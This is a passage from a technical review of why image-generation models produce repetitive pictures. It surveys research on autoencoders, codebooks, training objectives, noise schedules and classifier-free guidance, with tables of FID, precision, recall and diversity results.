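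In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues compared several autoencoders while developing the Krea 2 image generators. They first tried DC-AE, which compresses each side of a picture by up to 32 times. At the maximum, a square picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes a grid of 32 by 32 positions, each representing a block of 32 by 32 pixels. An autoencoder that compressed each side eightfold would keep 16 times as many positions. How much information survives also depends on the number of values stored at each position.

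Lee and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of DC-AE put a hard upper limit on fine detail. They instead chose the autoencoders of Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, which reconstructed pictures well and let the generator learn faster. Such a limit could explain lost detail in skin or fabric, but not why a generator keeps producing the same composition. An autoencoder that can reproduce both a flying bird and a perched one doesn't determine which the generator draws.

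Generators that use tokens may also be limited by their codebook, a fixed list of codes. If many codes are nearly alike, distinctions between images disappear before the generator starts to learn.

Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook*, traced some of this loss to the start of training. Developers often set the initial codes from the output of an untrained encoder, which places very different pictures close together. The codes tend to stay crowded in a small region. Zhao and colleagues first trained the autoencoder without a codebook, and added the codes only after the encoder had learned to separate pictures.

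They tested this change on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using small versions of two token-based generators and images 128 pixels wide. The codebook had 16,384 entries throughout. The table gives the effective number of codes in use, which counts frequent codes more heavily than rare ones, and the average perceptual difference between pairs of generated images.

| Generator | Codebook added | Effective number of codes | FID | Difference between pictures |
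|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | From the start | 2,802 | 12.88 | 0.633 |
| VAR | After the encoder had learned | 7,045 | 10.44 | 0.667 |
| MaskGIT | From the start | 925 | 14.75 | 0.668 |
| MaskGIT | After the encoder had learned | 5,312 | 14.60 | 0.677 |

The change raised variety modestly for both generators, so the codebook did impose a limit. MaskGIT used almost six times as many codes, but the difference between its pictures rose by only about 1%. For VAR, the rise was about 5%. The measure compares all pairs of generated pictures, including those from different classes, so it captures marginal diversity rather than variety among pictures generated from the same request. On a smaller collection of eye photographs, variety rose slightly with VAR, but MaskGIT's crowded codebook had not noticeably reduced its diversity before the change.

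The number of codes in use does not fully measure capacity either. Another method, SimVQ, raised VAR's effective number of codes to 6,920 without improving FID on reconstructed pictures. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the codes remaining too close together. But when they added SimVQ to the delayed codebook, the codes were closer together than in the original version, and the reconstructions were the best of all. The distance between codes therefore cannot fully explain the improvement.

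### Predicting a clean picture instead of noise

Working directly in pixels avoids the losses of an autoencoder but gives the network many more values to handle. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, showed that a limited network can cope much better if it predicts the clean picture instead of the noise. They used a mixture of a clean picture x and noise ε,

z = tx + (1 − t)ε,

where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. A network can predict x, ε, or the velocity v = x − ε, which flow-matching models use. Any one of these gives the other two. If the network predicts the noise, for example, the clean picture is

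x = (z − (1 − t)ε)/t.

With unlimited capacity, it wouldn't matter whether a network predicted the noise or the clean picture. Noise is harder for a limited network to predict because it varies independently in every dimension, while real pictures occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. To predict the noise exactly, the network has to preserve all of its random details, most of which it can discard when predicting the picture. Converting predicted noise into a picture also magnifies errors. At t = 0.1, an error in the noise becomes nine times as large in the picture.

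Li and He tested this with two-dimensional data placed in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. Their small network had five layers of 256 units each, too narrow to carry 512 independent values. It still recovered the data's pattern when it predicted the clean points, but when it predicted noise or velocity, it struggled at 16 dimensions and failed completely at 512. All three versions minimised the same squared error in velocity, so the network's size and the quantity it had to output explain the difference.

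Li and He found the same contrast in ImageNet pictures, which they divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels (768 colour values) or 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 colour values). Their networks worked well when they predicted clean patches but could fail catastrophically when they predicted noise or velocity. Narrowing part of the network even improved some results, because it forced the network to keep only useful information.

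These experiments are strong evidence that capacity can determine whether a diffusion model works at all, even when the loss stays the same. They also show that parameter count is a poor measure of capacity, because changing what the network predicts can make the same network sufficient. However, the models without enough capacity failed obviously, rather than producing a narrow range of polished pictures. This failure should also be less severe in a latent space, where the network has fewer values to predict.

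### Quality without guidance

Guidance can hide the faults of a trained network, so FID without guidance better measures what the network learned. If squared error itself prevented good results, enlarging the network or improving the latent space without changing the main loss should help only a little.

Larger networks do help. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) compares models trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels for 80 epochs, or passes through the data. Each model generated 50,000 images without guidance in 250 steps. Going from the large to the extra-large version lowered FID from 8.98 to 7.27 for a network called DDT, and from 7.68 to 6.81 for a modified version, DDT-RFE.

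Changes to the latent space and the network's internal features brought larger improvements. *SWIFT* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected published scores for ImageNet at the same size. Its own method changes the training target.

| Model | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | 9.62 | 2.27 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 8.30 | 2.06 |
| REPA | 5.90 | 1.42 |
| LightningDiT | 2.17 | 1.35 |
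| RAE | 1.51 | 1.13 |

REPA trains the network's internal features to match those of a model that has already learned to recognise pictures. LightningDiT uses a latent space shaped by such a model, and RAE builds its latent space directly from one. The difference between the two FID scores fell from 7.35 for DiT-XL/2 to 0.38 for RAE. The models also differ in architecture and training, and REPA adds a term to the loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the latent space. But they all rely mainly on squared error, so squared error cannot have forced the high FID of the earlier models.

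*DiffusionBench* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison, although its scores include guidance, with the strength tuned separately for each autoencoder. It varies the latent space but keeps the same training recipe and network design, with about 615 million parameters. FID was 3.07 with the Stable Diffusion XL autoencoder and 1.37 with FLUX.2's. A better latent space can thus more than halve FID without a larger network or a new loss.

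The latent space also affects how much a generator needs guidance. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) compares latent spaces from two recognition models, DINOv2 and MAE. The two spaces have the same layout and number of values per token. Guidance lowered FID from 28.00 to 12.69 in the MAE space but worsened the results in the DINOv2 space. When the generator worked directly in pixels, guidance lowered FID from 43.60 to 8.70.

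Song and colleagues' experiments suggest why. REPA barely changed a network's predictions near its training pictures but greatly changed them elsewhere. Squared error directly controls the predictions near the training pictures, but sampling mostly depends on the others. A representation that places similar-looking pictures close together helps the network generalize.

FID has limits as evidence here too. It uses features from a recognition network, so it could favour generators that rely on similar features. A better FID can also come with slightly less variety. In *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, the extra-large DDT-RFE had a better FID than the ordinary DDT but slightly lower recall, which measures how much of the variety in real pictures a generator covers.

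### Size and variety in text-to-image generators

Better FID on labelled photographs doesn't show that a larger text-to-image generator will produce varied images for a single prompt. A direct test would be to train several sizes of one generator on the same captioned pictures, sample from them without guidance, and compare the variety of images for each prompt with that of real pictures.

Larger models tended to produce slightly less varied images in the comparisons of released generators by Rassin and colleagues and by Teotia and colleagues, whereas the capacity explanation predicts more variety. But most of those models also differed in training data and tuning. The three sizes of DeepFloyd IF come closer to a controlled test, and their variety did not increase with size either.

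## Experiments that change the objective and keep the network

If the training objective limits a generator, the same network should do better when trained with a different objective. Researchers have tested this mostly by fine-tuning already trained generators with a new objective, which keeps the architecture and the number of parameters fixed. They have also compared similar networks trained with squared error and with cross-entropy.

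### A generator as its own discriminator

*Direct Discriminative Optimization* (DDO) adapts adversarial training to generators that already work well. Ordinary adversarial training needs a discriminator, a second network that estimates the probability that a picture is real. If half the pictures it receives are real and half are generated, its best estimate for a picture x is

d(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_ref(x)),

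where p_data(x) is the probability of x in the data and p_ref(x) is its probability under the generator. This estimate depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Anyone who had the best discriminator could therefore calculate the ratio, multiply it by p_ref and recover the data distribution.

Zheng and colleagues use this fact to do without the second network. They make two copies of a trained generator, freeze one as a reference and keep training the other, whose probabilities are p_θ. They then define the discriminator as

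d_θ(x) = p_θ(x) / (p_θ(x) + p_ref(x)).

At the start the copies are identical, so d_θ is ½ for every picture. The frozen copy generates a set of pictures, and training adjusts the other copy to minimise the usual discriminator loss,

−E_data[ln d_θ(x)] − E_ref[ln(1 − d_θ(x))].

The loss falls when d_θ rises for real pictures and drops for generated ones. Raising d_θ for a picture requires making that picture more probable under the trained copy than under the frozen one, so training the discriminator also trains the generator. With unlimited capacity, the loss is lowest when p_θ equals p_data.

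Suppose the frozen copy draws 30% white cats, 20% black and 50% grey, while the data contain 60% white and 40% black. The best discriminator gives white cats 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 2/3. Black cats also get 2/3, and grey cats get 0. A value of 2/3 means the trained copy draws that colour twice as often as the frozen one, so it draws 60% white cats, 40% black and no grey. Maximum likelihood has the same optimum but trains only on real cats, so it makes grey cats rarer only because the probabilities have to add up to 1. DDO pushes the probability of grey cats down directly.

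For a diffusion model, calculating p_θ(x) takes too long, so Zheng and colleagues replace the logarithm of p_θ/p_ref with a difference in squared errors. They give both copies the same noised picture and subtract the trained copy's error from the frozen copy's. The trained copy then has to denoise real pictures better than the frozen copy does, and generated pictures worse. DDO still uses squared error, but no longer simply minimises it.

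In practice, they also multiply the log ratio by a small number β, usually between 0.01 and 0.1, to keep the calculation stable. This moves the optimum past the data. With a suitable weight on the generated pictures, it becomes proportional to

p_data(x) · (p_data(x)/p_ref(x))^(1/β − 1),

which exaggerates whatever distinguishes the data from the frozen copy. If the data contain 60% white cats, the frozen copy draws 70% and β is 0.5, the optimum is about 49%. Training is thus useful early on but doesn't end at the data distribution. Zheng and colleagues stop each round early, use the best version as the next frozen copy and repeat. They ran between 12 and 28 rounds for the diffusion models and two for VAR, an autoregressive generator.

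The table gives their FID scores without guidance. The VAR scores also exclude the usual practice of discarding unlikely tokens during sampling.

| Generator | Parameters | Training pictures | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 56 million | CIFAR-10 | 1.79 | 1.30 |
| EDM2-S | 280 million | ImageNet, 64 pixels wide | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| EDM2-L | 777 million | ImageNet, 512 pixels wide | 1.96 | 1.26 |
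| VAR-d16 | 310 million | ImageNet, 256 pixels wide | 11.33 | 3.12 |
| VAR-d30 | 2.0 billion | ImageNet, 256 pixels wide | 4.74 | 1.79 |

### Size, spread and variety

On the smallest ImageNet images, replacing EDM2-S with the 1.1-billion-parameter EDM2-XL lowers FID from 1.58 to 1.33. DDO kept EDM2-S and lowered its FID to 1.31 in three rounds and eventually to 0.97. Extra training alone does not explain this kind of gain, because continuing with the original loss on CIFAR-10 brought no improvement. An FID of 1.58 was therefore not the best that a network the size of EDM2-S could reach.

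But this doesn't rule out capacity as part of the cause. Zheng and colleagues blame the combination of maximum likelihood and limited capacity, which makes a model spread its probability too widely. The gains for VAR show that the problem isn't limited to squared error, since VAR learns to predict tokens using a cross-entropy loss.

The scores are also a weak measure of variety. Zheng and colleagues don't report precision or recall. Besides FID, they report only the Inception Score, which rewards pictures that are easy to recognise and spread across classes, and they report it only for VAR. A generator that had lost most of its variety could hardly reach an FID of 0.97, but a smaller loss could go unnoticed. In their toy example, the fine-tuned model concentrates more on the main mode. Adversarial training has a poor record on variety. BigGAN, an adversarial network, had the least variety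 for each label in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*. Zheng and colleagues also chose the settings and stopping point of every round by FID, which probably makes the final scores look better than they should.

Spreading probability too widely leads to malformed pictures, which are nearly the opposite of the house style. But the original objective, in a network of limited capacity, could still lead to sameness indirectly, because it makes remedies for malformed pictures necessary, and these can narrow the output. Two common remedies are guidance and discarding unlikely tokens, which on its own lowered the FID of VAR-d16 from 11.33 to 3.62. After DDO, VAR-d16 scored 3.12 without either remedy, better than the 3.30 it had originally reached with both. Zheng and colleagues left text-to-image generators to future work, so it is unknown whether training one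 this way would give more varied pictures.

### Lost detail and the latent perceptual loss

A poor autoencoder limits the detail in a picture, but a generator can also supply less detail than its decoder could show. In *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives*, Berrada Ifriqi, Astolfi and colleagues (2025) suspected that squared error in latent space contributes to this shortfall. Squared error weights every latent value equally, but the decoder is much more sensitive to some changes than to others, so an error that is small in latent space can be obvious in the picture.

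The latent perceptual loss is a second term added to the training loss. To compute it, the true latent and the network's prediction are both passed part of the way through the decoder, and the resulting features are compared at several depths. Like the first term, it uses squared differences, but between features that are closer to the finished picture than the latents are. It is applied only when the noise is fairly light.

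Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues trained a 796-million-parameter network for 600,000 steps, then continued training it for 120,000 steps on larger pictures, with or without the extra term. The table gives the results on ImageNet at 512 pixels, with mild guidance. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones.

| Type of model | Extra term | FID | Precision | Recall |
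|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction | No | 4.88 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Noise prediction | Yes | 3.79 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Flow matching | No | 4.54 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Flow matching | Yes | 3.61 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Precision and recall both rose, though recall rose only slightly, so the pictures became sharper without losing variety. FID also improved for models trained on captioned pictures, from 8.79 to 7.27 on CC12M and from 8.81 to 8.30 on a private collection of 320 million stock images.

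The extra term mainly affected texture. It brought fine detail closer to that of real pictures but made medium-sized detail slightly less accurate. Part of the smooth look of generated skin and fabric could therefore come from the loss. Too little training is a less likely explanation, because the extra term helped more when the network had trained for longer. The term also made little difference when the sampler took few steps and the most difference at about 100 steps, so it wasn't just compensating for a coarse sampler.

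Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues blame both squared error's tendency to blur and the mismatch between the latent space and the decoder, but their main comparison can't separate the two. Another of their tests suggests that how the error is measured matters, because comparing finished pixels instead of the decoder's internal features gave worse results than adding no extra term. These findings don't explain repeated compositions or dramatic lighting.

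### The brightness fault in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion versions up to 2.1 had a fault that pulled every picture toward an average. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* that these versions always produced pictures of medium brightness, even for the prompt "Solid black background".

They traced the fault to the noise schedule, which sets how much noise training adds at each step. At the noisiest step, the network should have received pure noise, but it actually received

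0.068 × picture + 0.998 × noise.

The picture's small share is enough to reveal its overall brightness. For a picture 512 pixels wide, each channel of the latent space has 64 by 64 values. Averaging them reduces the noise to about 1/64, or 0.016. If the values in the clean picture average 1, they shift the noisy average by 0.068, more than four times as much. The network therefore learned to estimate the picture's average from the average of its input. But the sampler started from pure noise, whose average is always close to zero, so the network estimated medium brightness.

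Lin and colleagues changed the noise schedule so that the last training step used pure noise, and made the sampler start from that step. At pure noise, a network that predicts noise has nothing to learn because it can copy its input, so they trained it to predict a mixture of picture and noise. They also adjusted the guidance to prevent overexposure. After 50,000 steps of fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion 2.1 could generate very dark and very bright pictures. Its FID was 21.66, against 22.96 for a version fine-tuned on the same data without the changes. The difference is modest for such a visible fault, and the adjusted guidance may account for some of it.

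The fault came from a mismatch between training and sampling, and the correction kept the network's size and the squared-error loss. The corrected model also gives evidence on whether an averaged first prediction commits every run to the same picture. Lin and colleagues found that, given pure noise, the model made almost the same first prediction whatever the seed, and that runs differed from the second step onward. Its first prediction was closer to an average than the original model's, yet its finished pictures covered a wider range of brightness.

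Later developers adopted the correction. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes a generator whose noise can be up to 20,000 times as strong as the picture, compared with about 15 times in the original Stable Diffusion schedule. The NovelAI developers found that a ratio somewhere between 136 and 317 was enough to prevent the fault at their usual picture size. Flow-matching models normally avoid the fault because their mixture of picture and noise ends in pure noise. The fault is therefore unlikely to cause sameness in current generators.

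### Generators trained with cross-entropy

Autoregressive generators trained purely with cross-entropy can test whether squared error is the only cause of sameness.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization*, came close to changing only the loss. Both versions of their model used the same kind of network, a transformer that fills in a picture's tokens a few at a time. They trained the first with cross-entropy to predict a probability for every code in a fixed list. In the second, the transformer produced a list of numbers for each token, and a small denoising network used them to generate the token from noise. They trained this version with squared error. With the same tokenizer and no guidance, FID (lower is better) was 8.79 with cross-entropy and 7.82 with squared error. The extra denoising network may have contributed to this slight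 improvement, and FID doesn't show which version was more varied.

Kilian, Jampani and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis*, compared diffusion with next-token prediction at equal compute. They trained both kinds of generator on the same captioned web pictures, using similar transformers with roughly 130 million to 3.1 billion parameters. Next-token prediction followed prompts better. It also gave better pictures when compute was limited, but the trend suggested that diffusion would eventually catch up. The two methods needed different autoencoders, because next-token prediction works with tokens and diffusion with continuous values, so Kilian and colleagues chose a pair with similar reconstruction quality. They did not measure variety either.

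Yang, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured diversity in *DiverseAR*, but the released generators they compared differ in much more than their loss. They made 50 pictures for each of 50 prompts and calculated the average perceptual difference between pictures of the same prompt. The table also gives the score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions.

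| Generator | Type | Difference between pictures | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion | 0.791 | 0.37 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Diffusion | 0.740 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Diffusion | 0.729 | 0.62 |
| PixArt-α | Diffusion | 0.690 | 0.48 |
| LlamaGen | Autoregressive | 0.711 | 0.32 |
| Infinity-2B | Autoregressive | 0.556 | 0.72 |
| Infinity-8B | Autoregressive | 0.375 | 0.80 |

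The variety of LlamaGen's pictures falls within the range of the diffusion models, while pictures from both versions of Infinity vary much less. A generator can therefore produce similar pictures without being trained on squared error, though squared error may still contribute to sameness in diffusion models. The figures also partly reflect how well each generator follows its prompt, since one that ignores half of a prompt will seem varied. So will one that makes distorted pictures. When Yang and colleagues greatly increased the randomness of Infinity-2B's early choices, the difference between its pictures rose to 0.758, but its GenEval score fell to 0.593.

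The larger Infinity model produces a narrower range of images than the smaller one, which is the reverse of what the capacity explanation predicts. This is more surprising because the default sampling temperature was 1 for the larger model and 0.5 for the smaller. A higher temperature flattens the predicted probabilities, which should make the images more varied.

Much of Infinity's sameness seems to come from how it samples. It builds a picture from coarse to fine in 13 steps and represents each token as a string of bits. For every bit, the network predicts the probabilities of 0 and 1. The sampler then applies a rule called top-p, which keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to at least 97% and discards the rest. If a bit has a 98% chance of being 1, the sampler discards 0 and the bit is always 1. In the coarsest step, which helps set the layout, only about 10% of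 the bits were random.

Yang and colleagues raised the temperature in the early steps just enough to reach a chosen level of uncertainty. Without retraining, this increased the difference between Infinity-2B's pictures from 0.556 to 0.677 and slightly raised the model's GenEval score. The network could therefore make more varied pictures than it did at its default settings. It is less clear why its predictions were so confident, since cross-entropy does not reward excessive confidence. Infinity also uses guidance by default, which can make the probabilities more extreme.

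Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity Has Always Been There in Your Visual Autoregressive Models*, found another way to make Infinity's images more varied. In two early steps, they weakened the dominant component of the network's internal features. In the same steps, they strengthened the dominant component of the output to keep the image faithful to the prompt. On 30,000 COCO captions, recall rose from 0.316 to 0.385 for the smaller model and from 0.451 to 0.497 for the larger, and the images matched the captions about as well as before.

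This closely resembles how Kwon and colleagues changed the layouts of Stable Diffusion 3, by weakening a component they linked to squared error. Infinity's first steps are similarly decisive, although it is never trained to produce an average picture. Building a picture from coarse to fine may be enough to make the first steps decisive, whatever the training loss.

The larger Infinity model has higher recall than the smaller one, even though its pictures for any single prompt are more alike. Recall on COCO reflects variety across thousands of captions, which a model can increase by following each caption better. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time, often produce varied pictures. LlamaGen, one such model, takes 1,024 steps, while Infinity takes 13, so the small number of steps could partly explain why Infinity's pictures are so alike.

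Preference tuning can also affect comparisons of autoregressive generators. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) tuned LlamaGen and another autoregressive model, Janus-7B, toward higher rewards, using different penalties for moving away from the original model. The choice of penalty alone changed how varied the pictures were. On several measures, reverse KL gave the most varied pictures, despite its reputation for dropping modes.

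## Experiments on guidance and few-step sampling

Users can change the strength of guidance each time they generate a picture, so researchers can measure its effect on variety without changing the network, the loss or the training data.

In the most common version, classifier-free guidance, the sampler runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it. If D₁ is the prediction with the prompt and D₀ is the prediction without it, the sampler moves toward

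D_w = D₀ + w(D₁ − D₀),

where w is the guidance scale. Suppose that for one pixel, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white), D₀ is 0.1 and D₁ is 0.3. A scale of 1 gives 0.3, the ordinary prompted prediction, and a scale of 2 gives 0.5. At 7.5, the published scale for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the result is 0.1 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.6, which is brighter than white. The sampler moves only part of the way there before it makes a new prediction, so the finished pixel can still end up within range.

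### Turning guidance down

Backour and colleagues sampled Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 10,000 COCO captions with several guidance settings. The last column of the table gives the CLIP score, which measures how well the pictures match their captions.

| Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 21.20 | 0.464 | 0.612 | 0.241 |
| 4.5 (published) | 20.58 | 0.685 | 0.461 | 0.272 |
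| 4.5, only in a limited range of noise levels | 15.80 | 0.632 | 0.506 | 0.269 |
| Rising steadily during sampling, 3.28 on average | 13.91 | 0.652 | 0.541 | 0.267 |

Without guidance, recall was much higher, but far fewer of the pictures looked real. The two settings that reduced guidance for part of the sampling recovered some of the recall with little loss of precision. However, the result for no guidance depends on which features are used to measure recall. With features from DINOv2, another recognition model, recall was lowest without guidance, at 0.524, against 0.555 for the published scale. Both sets of features gave higher recall for the two varying settings than for the constant scale.

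These figures measure variety across captions, not among pictures from one prompt. Kwon and colleagues made ten pictures for each of 1,000 ImageNet labels and compared each generator's default guidance with a scale of 2. The Vendi score rose from 1.71 to 2.05 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 1.88 to 2.09 for FLUX.1-dev, and from 1.59 to 1.80 for SANA1.5. Lower guidance increased variety in all three, but the pictures for each label remained very similar. The results were less consistent on COCO captions. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, recall rose from 0.25 to 0.43, but the Vendi score fell from 2.29 to 1.83.

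Guidance seems to be most harmful at the start of sampling. Backour and colleagues trained a small ImageNet model and applied guidance at a scale of 2 in only one range of noise levels at a time. Under heavy noise, where sampling starts, the difference between D₁ and D₀ was fifteen times as large as the model's own error, and almost all of it came from conditioning on the label. Guidance in this range made FID worse. Under lighter noise, where the network's errors accounted for more of the difference, guidance improved FID by 4% to 10%.

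### Why guidance is not simple sharpening

The usual explanation is that guidance sharpens the distribution of pictures toward the prompt. Let p(x) be the probability of a picture x without a prompt, and p(c|x) the probability that someone would give that picture the caption c. A perfect prompted generator draws x with a probability proportional to p(x)p(c|x). Guidance supposedly raises the second factor to the power w:

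p_w(x) ∝ p(x) p(c|x)^w.

Suppose half the tables in the training pictures are wooden and half are glass, but people are 1.5 times as likely to write just "a table" for a wooden one. Pictures with that caption will then be 60% wooden. At w = 7.5, sharpening would raise the odds of a wooden table to 1.5^7.5 to 1, or about 21 to 1, so 95% of the tables would be wooden. If people were equally likely to write "a table" for both kinds, sharpening would not change the proportions.

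But guidance does not produce the sharpened distribution, because the sampler applies the formula to noisy pictures. Sharpening a noisy distribution gives a different result from adding noise to a sharpened one. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved that this difference matters for two classes of data on separate intervals of a line. Every point in a class fits its label perfectly, so sharpening should change nothing. With strong guidance, however, nearly all samples end up close to the edge of their interval farthest from the other class. Chidambaram and colleagues call this a drift toward "archetypes".

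The difference can be large even for bell curves. Let the prompted data be N(0, 1) and the unprompted data be N(0, 2), which has the same mean but twice the variance. Sharpening with w = 7.5 would give a variance of 1/(7.5 − 6.5/2), or about 0.24. The guided sampler instead gives

1 × (1/2)^(w − 1) = (1/2)^6.5 ≈ 0.011,

if it starts from very heavy noise and takes infinitely small steps with exact denoisers. That is about a twentieth of what sharpening predicts, and about a ninetieth of the variance in the prompted data. Guidance can therefore remove nearly all the variety even if the network has unlimited capacity and has reached the minimum of its loss.

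When the network does make errors, strong guidance can also spoil the pictures. In the example with two intervals, the sampler's path goes past the edge of the data and then returns. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that even a very small average error can stop the path from returning if the guidance is strong enough, because training rarely covers the region outside the data.

### Guiding a generator with a weaker copy

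Guidance greatly reduces variety, but Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) argue in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* that it also repairs malformed pictures. A network with limited capacity makes these pictures when its training objective favours mode covering, because it gives some probability to the gaps between real pictures. The unprompted network has to cover every kind of picture at once, so it spreads its probability even more widely. Moving the sample away from the unprompted network's prediction therefore pulls it out of the gaps and toward real pictures. Because the unprompted network also models a different set of pictures, the same movement exaggerates the effect of the prompt.

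To separate these effects, Karras and colleagues replaced the unprompted network with a smaller, less-trained version of the main one and gave both the same prompt. They call this autoguidance. D₁ and D₀ then model the same pictures and differ only in how well they do so. The table gives FID on ImageNet pictures 512 pixels wide.

| Main network | No guidance | Ordinary guidance | Ordinary guidance, limited range of noise | Autoguidance |
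|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| EDM2-S without labels | 11.67 | not applicable | not applicable | 3.86 |

With autoguidance, the small EDM2-S scored better than the much larger EDM2-XXL without guidance. A change in sampling can therefore make up for a large difference in capacity, at least on this measure.

The weaker network for EDM2-S was one size smaller and had a sixteenth as much training. FID was 2.13 when it was only smaller and 1.51 when it was only less trained, so most of the benefit came from the difference in training. The errors that autoguidance corrects may therefore come more from incomplete training than from the network's size.

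Karras and colleagues also deliberately damaged a trained network. Randomly switching off 5% of its internal signals worsened FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding this network with a copy that had lost 10% of its signals brought FID back to 2.55. Adding noise to the inputs instead gave a similar result. But guidance did not help when one network had lost signals and the other had received noise. Guidance seems to work only when the weaker network has the same kind of fault as the main one, in a more severe form.

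Karras and colleagues also compared images from ordinary guidance and autoguidance by eye. As the guidance scale rose, ordinary guidance turned an unusual palace into an idealised one, while autoguidance kept a wider range of compositions. In the text-to-image generator DeepFloyd IF, ordinary guidance simplified the style and layout of a blue jay on a basket of macarons, and autoguidance preserved more of both. They left measurements of precision and recall to future work.

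Backour and colleagues have since measured precision and recall for EDM2-XXL, using guidance scales tuned for FID. Recall was 0.737 with autoguidance and 0.685 with ordinary guidance, and DINOv2 features gave a similar gap. Precision was lower with autoguidance by one set of features and slightly higher by the other. So on labelled photographs, image quality can be improved with less loss of variety than ordinary guidance causes. The experiment doesn't cover text-to-image generators, which usually use much higher scales.

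### Guidance and the missing variance

Backour and colleagues found that guided predictions were further from the posterior mean than ordinary ones, which is evidence against the idea that guidance works by correcting errors. At its published guidance scale of 4.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a higher squared error than without guidance at every sampling step, by up to four times. For most of the models they tested, squared error was lowest at a scale of 1 or less, which means no extrapolation.

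They examined one of the EDM2 pairs of stronger and weaker networks for which Karras and colleagues had introduced autoguidance, using a much larger network as a stand-in for the exact posterior mean. The guided prediction was closest to this stand-in at a guidance scale of 0.75. FID was best at 1.7, where the guided prediction was farther from the posterior mean than even the weaker network's prediction, and so did worse on the training objective. The weaker network's prediction contained only about 60% of the stronger network's error, along with errors of its own, so moving away from it could not cancel the stronger network's error.

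Backour and colleagues propose that guidance instead restores the variance that posterior means lack. They assume that, for any noisy input, a network has been trained on only a limited number of clean pictures with similar noisy versions, and that it predicts the average of those clean pictures. With m such pictures, its prediction would scatter around the posterior mean with 1/m of the posterior variance, so separately trained networks would land on different sides of the mean.

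Suppose the weaker network averages 50 pictures and the stronger one averages 100. If their errors are independent, the guided prediction has

w²/100 + (w − 1)²/50

times the posterior variance. With w = 1 this is only 0.01. It reaches 1 at w = 6.4, where the guided prediction varies as much as a random draw from the plausible clean pictures. Guidance in this account enlarges a small random difference between two averages until it looks like a sample.

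To test the idea on real models, they added noise to real pictures and calculated the guidance scale at which the guided predictions would vary as much as the clean pictures. This doesn't require generating images or scoring their quality. The table compares the calculated scales with the published ones.

| Model | Calculated scale | Published scale |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.44 | 7.5 |
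| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 4.14 | 4.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.88 | 3.5 |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | 4.74 | 4.0 |
| EDM2-XXL, ordinary guidance | 5.73 | 1.20 |
| EDM2-XXL, autoguidance | 9.45 | 2.05 |

Across eleven models for images, video, sound and motion, the median error was 12%. Two other ways of averaging over the noise levels gave median errors of 19% and 24%, so the close match depends partly on the averaging method. The rule fails badly for the two EDM2 cases, which are not among the eleven. Backour and colleagues point out that the EDM2 developers chose their scales by searching for the best FID, while the developers of most other models probably chose theirs by eye.

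A small user study supports this explanation. Forty-one people compared pairs of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium pictures with the same caption and starting noise, casting 1,458 votes. They preferred the calculated scale of 4.14 to both the scale with the best FID (1.6) and the steadily rising guidance that had the highest recall among the guided settings above. They saw only one picture from each setting at a time, so a setting that produced much the same picture every time would not have lost votes for it. A developer who chooses the scale by looking at single pictures could therefore reduce variety without noticing.

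The direction of the added variance also matters. When Backour and colleagues used random noise to add the same amount of variance, FID worsened from 21.20 to 31.68, or to 36.64 when the noise varied in the same overall pattern as the data. Random noise disturbs features that are already clear in the noisy picture, whereas the difference between D₁ and D₀ mostly affects those that are still uncertain.

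The formula for the matching scale usually has two solutions, one positive and one negative. In the example with 50 and 100 pictures, the negative one is −5.1, which means starting from the weaker network and moving away from the stronger one. Backour and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, a generator trained on openly licensed pictures. FID improved when they moved either generator's predictions away from the other's, while every mixture of the two was worse than either alone. This result is hard to explain if guidance only cancels the errors of a worse model. Some other pairs did not behave this way, and the researchers don't know why.

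### How more variance can mean less variety

According to Backour and colleagues, guidance can restore variance and still make pictures more alike because a trained network's errors are fixed. A given pair of networks always makes the same error for the same input, and nearly the same error for similar inputs. Guidance enlarges that error and so pushes all the nearby paths in one direction. If the error were instead a new random draw for every picture, some paths would move toward black cats and others toward white ones.

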